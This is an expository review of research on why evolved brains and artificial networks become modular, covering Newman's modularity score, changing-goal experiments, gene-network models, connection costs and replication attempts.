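# Why evolved brains and trained networks become modular: noise, compact genomes and the structure of tasks

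## What modularity is, how it is measured and why it needs explaining

Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into modules, which are groups of units that connect densely to one another and sparsely to the rest of the network. The idea applies to anything that can be drawn as points joined by links, such as neurons and their synapses, genes that switch one another on and off, or artificial neural networks, which are computer models built from simple units that each add up their inputs and pass on a number. Biologists find modules nearly everywhere they look. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) traces them from organs through tissues and cells down to proteins, and within the brain from single neurons up to networks of cortical areas.

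Artificial networks are mostly less modular than brains. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, contrast their usual dense wiring with the human brain, where the hippocampus deals with novel situations and the amygdala with emotional control. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, note that recent evidence has raised questions about how far the brain is specialized in this way. Still, the contrast is puzzling, because natural selection and the programs that produce artificial networks work in much the same way. Both make small changes to a network and keep what works better, yet natural selection tends to produce modules and the programs often don't.

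The word "modularity" refers to two properties. Structural modularity is modularity of the wiring, while functional modularity means that different groups of units serve different sub-tasks. Researchers can measure structural modularity from a wiring diagram alone. Measuring functional modularity takes an experiment, such as knocking out one group to see whether only one ability suffers, or training a second, small network to decode a particular fact from one group's activity.

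### Newman's score, Q

The usual yardstick for structural modularity is Q, a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains the reasoning. Counting the links between groups does not work, because putting every unit into one group brings the count to zero and reveals nothing. A good division has fewer links between groups than chance would give. In symbols:

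$$Q = \sum_i \left[\frac{l_i}{L} - \left(\frac{d_i}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the modules i of a proposed division. L is the total number of links in the network, and l_i is the number of links with both ends inside module i. The degree of a unit is the number of links that touch it, and d_i is the sum of the degrees of all units in module i. The squared term is the share of links expected inside module i if every link were cut in half and the halves were rejoined at random. The L links have 2L ends, and d_i of these are in module i, so a random link has both ends there with probability (d_i/2L)².

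In a network of two equal groups with no links between them, each group holds half of the links and half of the link ends, so each term is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25, and Q = 0.5. If the groups instead have 9 internal links each and 2 links between them, L is 20. Each group then has 18 link ends from its internal links and 2 from the links between the groups, so d_i = 20, and each term is 9/20 − (20/40)² = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Q is therefore 0.4, a fifth lower than in the first network.

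Q measures a particular division of a network into modules, and any network can be divided in many ways. The Q that researchers report for a network is usually the highest value their algorithm found.

The highest possible Q depends on the number of modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy show in *Resolution limit in community detection* that m equal, disconnected groups score 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. A Q of 0.4 is therefore close to the maximum for a network of two modules and far below it for a network of ten. The division with the highest Q can also merge obvious modules. In their example, thirty groups of five units are joined in a ring by single links, and every unit is linked to all others in its group. Treating each group as a module scores 0.876, which is lower than the 0.888 for treating neighbouring pairs of groups as modules.

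Sparse wiring also raises Q by itself, which will cause trouble later, because several of the mechanisms on offer make networks sparse. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, work out the score of a network in which each unit links only to its two neighbours in a line or ring: 1 − 2/√S for S units. A plain ring of 100 units thus scores 0.8, with nothing in it that looks like a module. Random networks do well too. If each pair of S units has a link with probability p, the score comes to roughly

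$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pS}\right)^{2/3}$$

For 200 units with about four links each, this gives a Q of 0.54, even though no groups were built into the network. There are so many ways to split 200 units that some split captures far more internal links than the average one. With twice as many links, Q drops to 0.34. Q is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline of random networks of the same size and density. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes a normalised version that accounts for the random average and the highest possible value.

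Q does not measure function either. Béna and Goodman built a network from two modules of 25 units and showed each module an image of one handwritten digit. The right answer depended on the digits and on whether they had the same parity, so the modules needed to exchange about one bit. They then varied the share of possible connections between the modules that were present. Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of those connections were present, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. This is a toy network, but one counterexample is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee specialised function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowered accuracy and gave the clusters no meaningful role in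 the task.

*Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* reports a mean Q of 0.37 for human brain networks derived from imaging, with three or four modules in a typical person. The links in those networks represent correlated activity between places in the brain, so these figures don't measure the modularity of its wiring.

### How a computer finds a network

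An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate networks, each with a genome that describes it. The program builds each network from its genome, tests it on the task and gives it a fitness score. Fitter networks leave more copies, random mutations alter the copies, and the cycle repeats. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, started each main run with 1,000 random networks and continued for 25,000 generations. Each copy had a 20 per cent chance of gaining one connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and other mutations made small changes to the strengths of connections and the thresholds of units. If performance is the only goal, a network's wiring affects its fitness only through its performance.

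Gradient descent, the standard way to train modern AI, improves a single network. Training usually begins with neighbouring layers fully connected and the connection strengths, called weights, set at random. The program runs the network on a small random batch of examples, combines its errors into one number, the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with a new batch. Weights seldom become exactly zero, so a researcher who wants to calculate Q for a trained network must first decide how to turn weights into links.

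Evolutionary algorithms also differ in how the genome describes the network. A direct encoding lists every connection separately. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) defines it as an encoding that uses each gene at most once. Large networks need long genomes under a direct encoding, and the number of possible genomes grows exponentially with their length. An indirect encoding contains rules that the program uses to generate the connections. *Born to Learn* (2017) describes a well-known example, HyperNEAT, in which every neuron has a position in space. Evolution changes a small second network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight between them. The program queries this second network once for each possible connection, which can mean a million queries for a thousand neurons. Regular patterns are easier to encode this way than arbitrary exceptions.

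Clune and colleagues used a direct encoding, in which each mutation acts on one connection, but organisms do not work that way. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a body typically has more components than its genome, and that this shortfall is very large for big brains, where it is called the genomic bottleneck.

### The retina task

Many of the experiments on modularity use the same small task. An artificial retina has eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible images. Certain patterns on the left half count as an object, and a slightly different set counts on the right. The network receives all eight pixels and must determine whether there are objects on both the left and the right. Clune and colleagues call this version L-AND-R. Another version, L-OR-R, asks whether there is an object on either side. A network's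 performance is the percentage of the 256 images it classifies correctly.

Four pixels determine the answer for the left side, the other four determine the answer for the right, and the final output depends only on those two yes-or-no answers. An engineer would build a detector for each side and a unit to combine their outputs. Because the sub-tasks are so clear, it is easy to check a network's function as well as its structure. Clune and colleagues split each evolved network in two at the division with the highest Q and checked whether the left and right pixels fell in different parts. They also searched for single units whose output answered one of the two sub-questions perfectly. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) deliberately removed the division between sub-tasks by making all eight pixels a single pattern to detect, which left no separable halves for a network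 to exploit.

### Why modular networks are hard to find

Even this problem has about 10⁹⁰ candidate networks, because Clune and colleagues allowed 129 adjustable values with five settings each. They generated more than two billion networks at random, and all of them performed poorly. So they ran a separate search that rewarded both accuracy and novelty, counting a network as novel if its combination of Q and wiring cost was unlike those already found. This search found networks with perfect scores across the whole range of modularity, from tangled to cleanly divided.

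Modularity needs explaining because selection for performance alone does not favor it. A non-modular network that gets all 256 images right has the same fitness as the engineer's modular design. There are also far more ways to wire a network with cross-connections than without them, so a search that stops at the first network with a perfect score will most likely stop at a non-modular one. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, selection for performance alone did produce non-modular networks.

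Modules let a lineage change one part without breaking the others, which improves its evolvability, or how readily it finds improvements through mutation and selection. But this benefit arrives generations later, when conditions change, while selection acts on which organisms reproduce now. Clune and colleagues call selection for evolvability indirect at best and doubt that it is strong enough to account for the modularity in nature.

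Evolution sometimes fails to find a modular design even when it would immediately raise fitness. Qin and colleagues evolved networks of ten genes that had to maintain either of two patterns of activity. The first five genes behaved identically in both patterns and the last five flipped, so the natural modules were the two sets of five. Modular networks appeared but remained a minority. When the researchers took non-modular networks with high fitness and deleted every link between the two sets, fitness often increased. They could not fully explain why evolution had not removed those links.

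An explanation of modularity therefore has to identify an immediate advantage of modular networks or a reason the search is more likely to find and keep them. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* makes a related distinction between proposals in which modularity is itself advantageous, for instance through robustness, and those in which it is a side effect, for instance of gene duplication.

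### Three places where noise can enter

Several of these proposals involve noise, which can be of three kinds. Operating noise is random error in a network's units while it runs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studies operating noise that grows with a unit's activity. Construction noise is random error in turning a genome or a list of parameters into a working network. In biology this is called developmental noise, and Draghi and Whitlock (2015) note that selection for a single best form should reduce it, at least until the disadvantages of doing so outweigh the benefits. Search noise is randomness in the process of evolving or training a network. It affects which mutations occur, which individuals leave offspring, what scores they get on a noisy test and which examples land in a training batch.

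Operating noise favors robustness because networks that tolerate errors score better on average. Construction noise also favors robustness, because a genome does well only if the imperfect networks built from it work. Search noise changes which networks the search reaches and keeps, but not how well a finished network performs.

A single experiment can contain more than one kind of noise. Qin and colleagues scored a network on 75 disturbed versions of a target pattern, each made by flipping every gene with probability 0.15, and checked whether the network recovered. Recovery is therefore part of the task, much as it would be under operating noise. But the program drew 75 new patterns every generation, so the score of an unchanged network varied from one generation to the next, which is search noise. Drawing the patterns once and reusing them removes this variation but keeps the disturbance.

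### Four explanations

The task explanation is that modules arise because the problems a network faces have separable parts, especially when its goals change but keep combining the same sub-problems in new ways. The wiring explanation is that every connection takes up material, energy and space, so selection for less wiring produces modules. The noise explanation is that random error favours modular wiring, whether the error is in the working network, in its construction or in the search for a good network. The genome explanation is that a small genome cannot list all the connections of a large brain, and the compact rules that fit in it generate modules.

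## Tasks made of separable parts, and goals that change part by part

The task explanation starts from the fact that temperature, terrain and food supply can change independently. An animal whose climate turns colder needs a better way to keep warm, but it can go on walking and digesting as before. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, point out that organisms have to digest food, avoid predators and reproduce in every environment, and that only the details and combinations differ. Cells likewise have to stick to their neighbours and exchange signals in every tissue. An organism with a separate part for each job could adapt to new conditions by changing only one part.

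This idea could apply at every scale of biology, from proteins to brains. It also predicts that the boundaries between modules should fall between demands that vary independently. Demands that never change, or that always change together, give no reason for separate parts.

*Project Intro* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) connects the idea with the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which a short summary of one part of the world usually holds most of the information that matters to the other parts. A tank of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are nearly all that anyone outside the tank needs to know. If the world divides up this way, systems adapted to it might divide up in the same places. A modular world makes modular solutions possible but doesn't guarantee them. The retina task of the previous section divides cleanly in two, yet selection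 for performance alone still produces tangled networks for it.

### Kashtan and Alon's experiments

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that networks evolve to be modular when their goals change over time. They evolved networks under modularly varying goals, a series of goals that combine the same sub-problems in different ways.

In one experiment the networks were logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs "false" only if both are true. Each circuit received four true-or-false inputs, x, y, w and z, and had to compute one of two functions:

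$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

$$G_2 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals contain the same two XOR sub-problems and differ only in whether they combine the answers with AND or OR. When the goal was always G₁, evolution typically produced compact circuits with no visible parts. When the goal switched between G₁ and G₂ every 20 generations, it typically produced modular ones. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) show an example of each in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. The fixed-goal circuit has ten gates. The switching-goal circuit has eleven, arranged as two XOR modules and a third module that computes AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

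The second experiment used the retina task and alternated the goal between L-AND-R and L-OR-R. Networks evolved on L-AND-R alone were non-modular. Those evolved on the alternating goals had one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal switched.

Changing goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan and Alon's group measured the median number of generations needed to reach a perfect solution from random starting genomes. The harder the goal, the more the switching helped. In the logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long had about five times the speed-up. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (2025) cites this result in its study of groups of simulated agents whose task changes periodically.

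Parter and colleagues studied how the evolved circuits adapt when the goal changes every 20 generations, in runs of 100,000 generations. They varied the goal by replacing one XOR at a time with EQ, which is true when its two inputs match. Each switch changed about half of the correct answers, but after a few thousand generations the circuits could adapt with only one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits evolved on a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations to adapt when their goal suddenly changed.

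Circuits that had evolved under changing goals also adapted quickly to some new goals, but only if those goals had the same form as the old ones: one function of x and y, another of w and z, and a third to combine the results. They adapted to randomly chosen goals as slowly as the fixed-goal circuits, or more slowly. Random mutations also damaged them more easily. Varying goals had made them sensitive to mutation in a few useful places.

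### Why a changing goal favours modules

Suppose the engineer's modular design and a tangled network, in which most units respond to a mixture of pixels from both sides, both score perfectly on L-AND-R. The goal then changes to L-OR-R. The modular design only needs a lower threshold on its final unit, so that one positive answer activates it instead of two. The tangled network may need changes to many connections, and each change may also break something that worked.

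Suppose a given mutation appears in one copy in a thousand. In a population of 1,000, a network that needs only that mutation will get it in about one generation. If a network needs two mutations, and neither helps without the other, both will appear together in one copy in a million, or about once in a thousand generations. By then the goal has changed back many times. The modular network needs only one mutation, so its descendants recover sooner after each switch and leave more copies. After many switches, the survivors are networks whose parts match the shared sub-problems.

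Kashtan and colleagues made a model of this process that is simple enough to solve exactly. The evolving system is a 2 × 2 table of connection strengths, A, which turns two input numbers, v, into two output numbers, Av. Leaving out a constant, its fitness is

$$F = -\varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 - \lVert Av - u \rVert^2$$

Here u is the desired output, and a_ij is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. The first term penalises strong connections, with a small weight ε, and the second penalises wrong outputs. The system is modular if each output depends only on its own input, which means a₁₂ and a₂₁ are zero.

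The first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). This requires a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 1. The modular solution has two connections of strength 1 and a penalty of 2ε. A system with all four connections at ½ also gives the right output, but its penalty is only ε, because the penalty depends on the square of each connection's strength, and one connection of strength 1 adds more than two of strength ½. A fixed goal therefore favours the non-modular system.

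The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. This goal alone also has a non-modular best solution. But both equations hold only when a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0. The second row works out the same way, so only the modular system meets both goals.

The model also explains the speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues let the connection strengths climb the slope of the fitness function. Under a fixed goal, the system quickly reaches the line of correct solutions, at a rate of 2(2 + ε), then moves slowly along it towards the one with the weakest connections overall, at a rate of 2ε. If ε is 0.01, these rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the second stage is about 200 times slower. When the goal switches, the system moves quickly from one line towards the other, and it soon reaches the point where they cross.

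The same model shows the limits of the effect. If the goals are chosen at random in three or more dimensions, their solutions usually do not cross, and switching leaves the system stuck between them and bad at both goals. If the goals share a non-modular solution, evolution quickly finds it. Varying the goals therefore favours whatever they have in common, modular or not. If a modular system is left with a single goal, its modularity decays over a time of about 1/ε.

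In the two-by-two model, unlike the logic circuits, one system can satisfy both goals and then needs no further mutations. No circuit can compute G₁ and G₂ at once, so a lineage has to mutate after every switch, and modular circuits have the advantage of adapting faster. Kashtan and colleagues get the same answer for the two-by-two model by averaging fitness over the two goals. They also study a version closer to the circuits, in which the goals need slightly different modules. The system then moves back and forth between two neighbouring modular solutions, if each goal lasts long enough for it to adapt but not so long that it drifts away from modularity.

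Modularity may evolve even when goals don't change. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) starts from the same kind of line, on which any two strengths that add up to 1 are equally good. Simulations usually mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength, and populations then spread out along the line. If mutations instead multiply the strength by a random number, small connections tend to stay small, and populations collect near the ends of the line, where one of the two connections is almost zero. With a fixed goal made of separable parts, multiplicative mutations produced modular systems, while additive mutations did not. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication also describes real mutations better, for instance how several mutations together affect an enzyme's activity. If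 they are right, simulated networks are tangled partly because they are mutated in an unrealistic way.

### Several patterns held by one network

If the two goals can be averaged, they could just as well apply at the same time. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) tested this in gene networks. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome, but a skin cell and a nerve cell need different genes to be active, so one network must be able to hold several patterns of activity.

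Their model has ten genes, numbered 0 to 9, each either active or inactive. The genome is a list of interactions in which one gene activates or represses another. An inactive gene pushes its targets in the opposite direction to an active one. At every time step, each gene adds up the influences on it and becomes active if the total is positive, and inactive otherwise. The program repeats this update until the network settles into a stable pattern.

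A network's fitness depends on how reliably it settles into a target pattern. The program flips each gene in the target with a certain probability, runs the network from there and counts how many genes end up wrong. It does this 500 times and averages the results, so a network scores well only if it can recover the pattern from many nearby starting points. If there are two targets, the program averages the network's scores on them.

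Each population began as 100 copies of one network with 20 random interactions. In every generation, networks reproduced in proportion to their fitness, and each gene had a 5 per cent chance of gaining or losing a regulator. Genes with many regulators were more likely to lose one, which kept the networks sparse, with two or three regulators per gene.

For the first 500 generations, selection favoured only one gene activity pattern, pattern I. For the next 1,500, it favoured both pattern I and a new pattern II. Genes 0–4 had the same activity in both patterns, and genes 5–9 had opposite activity.

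The model's rules give a reason to expect two modules. Suppose gene 7, which is active in one pattern and inactive in the other, influences gene 2, which must stay the same in both. Gene 7's push on gene 2 reverses between the patterns, so the interaction helps in one and harms in the other. An interaction from gene 2 to gene 7 has the same problem, because a constant push acts on a gene that has to change. Interactions within either set of five genes can help in both patterns. A network can still work with a few harmful interactions if others outweigh them, but it will recover less reliably from a disturbed starting state.

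In most of 200 populations, modularity rose after selection began to favour both patterns, and in a longer run it stayed at the higher level for at least 10,000 generations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where two equal modules can score at most 0.5. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner also compared each network with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of links per gene. On their normalised scale, 0 is the random networks' average score and 1 is their highest. The example rose from −0.1 to 0.7, so a few of the random networks probably scored higher than the evolved one. The place where the networks divided is hard to explain by chance, because across 300 populations, genes from the same set of five increasingly ended up in the same module and genes from different sets in different modules.

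The controls fit this account. Modularity rose when the two patterns differed in three genes or in seven, and when both patterns were random. It did not rise in populations that continued with pattern I alone, or in populations without selection. It also did not rise when all ten genes differed, even though every population evolved networks that could hold both patterns. In that case every gene reverses, so any interaction can help in both patterns, and there are no groups of genes to separate.

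A third pattern that divided the genes into more and smaller groups raised modularity further and increased the number of modules. Modular networks were also easier to extend. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner took networks that could already hold three patterns and selected for a fourth that combined genes 0–4 from one of these with genes 5–9 from another. Fitness rose much faster than when the fourth pattern was random. Parter and colleagues' circuits also adapted quickly, but in this experiment no goal had been withdrawn and brought back.

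*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), a later study of the same kind of model, again found that modularity rises under selection for two patterns, and that it rises more in sparser networks. The rate at which the test disturbs the starting pattern also contributes to the increase. The structure of the task may therefore not explain all of the increase in this model, since the task also includes recovery from disturbance. Qin and colleagues later reran this model, with the mixed results described in the previous section.

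For brains, simultaneous demands seem more relevant than alternating ones, because an animal has to see, walk and remember with the same wiring. Artificial networks can also face several demands at once, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports functional modules in networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks.

### A failed replication and a successful one

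McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq worked on modularity at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to AI safety research, with the researcher John Wentworth as their mentor. They tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference.

McDougall and colleagues called this a mostly failed replication. They did not attempt the logic circuits, and they used a simpler way of choosing parents than the original. They doubted that this difference mattered, since an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested should survive small changes in the set-up.

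They offered two explanations. Their search may have been unable to find the modular solutions, or switching repeatedly between the same two goals may have selected for networks tuned to that switch. A few of the many non-modular networks that solve L-AND-R may be only a mutation or two away from solving L-OR-R, and these would adapt as fast as a modular network. A modular network would adapt faster only when the change was new. The team therefore proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set of goals with the same sub-problems and never using one twice.

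The second explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the original result, because Kashtan and Alon also switched back and forth between the same two goals. It also doesn't fit well with Parter and colleagues' circuits, which repeatedly went through the same few goals but could still adapt quickly to new goals of the same form.

McDougall's sequence of posts, *Selection Theorems* (2022), records that the project continued after the camp. The retina result still had not replicated when the team published a list of experiments for others to run. The list included a repeat of the logic-circuit experiment, and Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it.

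The best evidence that changing goals increase modularity comes from Clune and colleagues, who used the same task and nearly the same mutations as Kashtan and Alon. Under a fixed goal and selection for performance alone, their networks had a median Q of 0.18. Alternating the goals raised modularity. At the most effective switching rate, it was about as high as in networks evolved under a fixed goal with a connection cost, which had a median Q of 0.42. Combining alternating goals with a connection cost raised it further. The effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly. Clune and colleagues also used a different selection algorithm, so the effect does not depend on Kashtan and Alon's exact method of choosing parents. The effect is probably real but less robust than the first reports suggested. A success by an independent group is stronger evidence than a failure with a simplified set-up,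 though it would help to know which setting made the difference.

Alternating goals also failed to produce modules in a model of hosts and parasites evolving against each other. *On the role of sparseness* and the original gene-network study presented both targets together, and *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) confirms that Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's two patterns raise modularity. But when the targets alternated during host-parasite evolution, modularity did not rise under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest, which should have given the network a natural place to divide. The alternation may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in how they represent gene activity and in what kind of disturbance the networks face. Still, the evidence that shared parts produce modules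 is more consistent when a network must meet several demands at once than when it meets them in turn.

### How often nature changes its goals, and whether selection can look ahead

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's main objection to varying goals as an explanation is that much of biology doesn't seem to face them. The gene network that lays out the segments of a fruit fly's body is a well-known module that does similar work in many other insects. It is hard to believe that this network stays separate because the demands on a fly's segments keep changing. Clune and colleagues likewise note that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough to produce modules.

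The required speed depends on the organism. Twenty generations take less than a day for some bacteria in good conditions, but about 500 years for humans. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) provides some supporting evidence, reporting that the modularity of bacterial metabolism correlates with the variability of the environment. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner reply that this fits their own account equally well. A bacterium in a changing environment usually adjusts by switching genes on and off, without waiting for mutations, so its network has to hold several patterns of gene activity in any case.

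A modular change is also hard to define. McDougall and colleagues suggest that a change from one goal to another is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only within a single module. A reader pointed out that if a network can do its job with a tenth of its connections, all the changes can go in that tenth while the unused connections stay the same, so almost any change counts as modular. The team agreed that this was a flaw. Without a better definition, nobody can measure how modular a real environment is.

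The remaining objection is that selection favors evolvability only when conditions change, as the previous section noted, and until then nothing protects a network's modularity. Kashtan and colleagues note that simulations lose modularity rapidly even when they start with a modular solution, because there are so many possible connections between modules that one of them nearly always raises fitness. Selection for evolvability can therefore preserve modularity only if goals change often enough to keep these connections from building up.

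Sexual reproduction could make this harder, because it can separate a modular wiring plan from the useful mutation that the plan made possible. In Parter and colleagues' simulations, the results held with and without this genetic mixing. However, the goal in those simulations changed every 20 generations, so modular lineages benefited at short, regular intervals.

None of this is evidence against Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's mechanism. In their model, an interaction between the two sets of genes makes a network less reliable at its current task, so selection can remove the interaction even if future generations don't benefit. This requires a stronger assumption about the task, that its parts interfere with each other. They hardly interfere in the retina task with a fixed goal, since networks with many cross-connections can still score perfectly.

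Clune and colleagues add that selection for evolvability can't begin until a network is already modular enough to adapt faster. Something else may have to produce the first modules, and they propose the cost of connections. Changing goals could then strengthen those modules.

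## The cost of connections

According to the wiring explanation, modules are a by-product of limiting connections. Connections use material and energy, and long ones delay signals. Clune and colleagues trace the idea to an 1899 work by Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience. They also cite several studies suggesting that evolution has minimised the total length of wiring in nervous systems, by avoiding long connections or by arranging neurons to shorten the connections between them.

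Selection for less wiring could produce modules because some connections are easier to do without than others. In the retina task, a detector for the left side doesn't need a connection from a right pixel. That connection can still persist if the rest of the network compensates for it, but when there is a penalty for each connection, a network that does equally well without it has an immediate advantage. This explanation doesn't require changing goals or selection for a benefit that arrives generations later.

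### The retina task with a price on wiring

Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the fixed goal L-AND-R in two treatments of 50 runs each. One treatment selected for performance alone. The other also selected for a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The pixels and the output had fixed positions, and the program placed all other units where they minimized the cost, so selection did not penalize networks for a poor layout.

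The program gave performance more weight than cost. To choose a parent, it picked two networks at random and, 75 per cent of the time, compared only their performance. The other 25 per cent of the time, a network won if it was at least as good as its rival on both measures and better on one. The results were similar when cost counted in every comparison.

The connection cost raised the median Q from 0.18 to 0.42 and also changed what the parts of the networks did. The left and right pixels fell into separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with a cost, and in none of the runs without one. In 39 per cent of the runs with a cost, one unit in the network answered the left question perfectly and another did the same for the right question. No network evolved without the cost had such a pair.

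Networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better. The median one classified all 256 images correctly, compared with 98 per cent for networks selected for performance alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks evolved with the cost had fewer connections, and so fewer values to tune.

Several controls support the result. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also raised Q. Shuffling the positions of the pixels, so that left and right were no longer neighbours, still gave a median Q of 0.35. Replacing the penalty with a random number did not raise Q, so the two-objective algorithm alone does not explain the increase. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not make the networks sparser or modular.

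The effect also appeared in logic problems. When the task consisted of five separate XOR problems, networks evolved with a connection cost had separate modules for them in nearly every run, while networks evolved for performance alone almost never had them. Clune and colleagues report that another group later found the same effect when optimising the architecture of computer chips.

### Why cheap networks are modular, and what follows

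The search for perfect networks described in the first section explains much of this. Clune and colleagues used it to draw a map with connection cost on one axis and Q on the other, and marked the best performance they could find at each point. Below a connection cost of about 125, perfect networks were more modular the lower their cost, and those with the lowest cost were all highly modular.

Selection for performance alone did not push populations out of the high-cost, non-modular part of the map, and many stayed in areas where even the best networks made mistakes. Adding a connection cost moved populations towards the low-cost, modular part, which contained networks that performed perfectly.

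Networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster to a new goal. Clune and colleagues took 50 perfect networks from each treatment, made 1,000 copies of each and switched the goal from L-AND-R to L-OR-R. The median time to a new perfect solution was 3 generations for networks evolved with the cost and 65 for those evolved without it. When the goal switched from L-OR-R to L-AND-R, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. Modularity may not fully explain the difference, because the networks evolved with the cost were also smaller and the cost still applied to them after the switch.

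Still, the experiment supports the proposal that a connection cost could produce the first modules, which changing goals could then strengthen. The networks became modular while the goal stayed the same, and they had an advantage as soon as it changed.

### Q can rise without separate sub-tasks

Clune and colleagues also tried a task without separable parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. This requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost still raised Q, but less than on the ordinary retina task. They also found that, among randomly generated networks, those with low connection costs tended to have higher Q, regardless of performance.

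Part of the rise in Q on the retina task may therefore come from sparse wiring, an effect described in the first section. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that random networks of ten units had a mean Q of 0.278 with 20 links and 0.135 with 50. A connection cost can thus double Q by removing links, without sorting the units into meaningful groups.

The stronger evidence is the match between the modules and the task. There are 35 ways to divide eight pixels into two groups of four, and only one separates left from right, so sparse wiring alone would rarely produce it. The length cost favours that division somewhat, because neighbouring pixels can reach the same unit through shorter connections. But shorter connections don't explain why single units computed the left and right answers perfectly. At least in this task, the cost produced functional modularity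 as well as a higher score.

### Selection for performance in robots and larger networks

Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and sparsity*, evolved neural networks in physical robots. The robots, called Tadros, swam in a round tank about three metres across by flapping a tail. Their fitness was the amount of light they collected, with no cost for connections. Each robot's network had two light sensors, six hidden units and two outputs that controlled the tail, with 60 possible connections. The team tested ten networks per generation for ten generations, starting from random wiring.

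Average fitness doubled, but neither modularity (Q) nor sparsity showed an upward trend, and Q averaged only 0.085. Across the 100 networks, sparser ones had higher Q, with a correlation of 0.407. Livingston and colleagues also estimated each trait's effect on fitness within each generation, and some measure of sparsity always had a stronger effect than Q. They conclude that selection acts on sparsity and that modularity is a by-product.

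This is weak support for the wiring explanation. Sparsity accounts for about a sixth of the variation in Q, and we would expect some correlation from the way Q works. The experiment also ran for only ten generations, compared with Clune and colleagues' 25,000, and a programming error made the hidden units' signals oscillate wildly. A network that the team designed by hand was more informative. It had only four connections, arranged as two separate paths from sensor to output, and it collected nearly twice as much light as the best evolved robot did in its best trial. Selection for performance had not come close to this sparse, modular design.

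Perhaps modules become useful only in larger networks, which would make small networks a poor test. Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, found some support for this. They compared networks with fixed wiring and let only the connection strengths evolve. The small modular network performed worse than one of the two small non-modular networks, but the large modular network usually performed as well as or better than both large non-modular ones.

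In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh (2016) then let the wiring evolve too. The standard network had 96 inputs, 48 hidden units and one output, and had to respond to 100 input patterns and ignore 156 others. Each possible connection between inputs and hidden units had a one in a thousand chance per generation of switching on or off. After 10,000 generations, about half of the 4,608 possible connections were on, and the networks were no more modular than randomly rewired ones. They also performed worse than networks of the same size with fixed wiring, so evolution had got stuck at a poor solution.

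Tosh tried larger networks, different mutation rates, another task, starting without any of these connections, and preventing lost connections from coming back, but none of this produced modules. Tosh succeeded by training a single small module, duplicating it together with its connection strengths, giving the copy new inputs and letting the strengths continue to evolve. Repeating this produced networks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 modules. Performance fell after each duplication, then generally rose above its earlier level.

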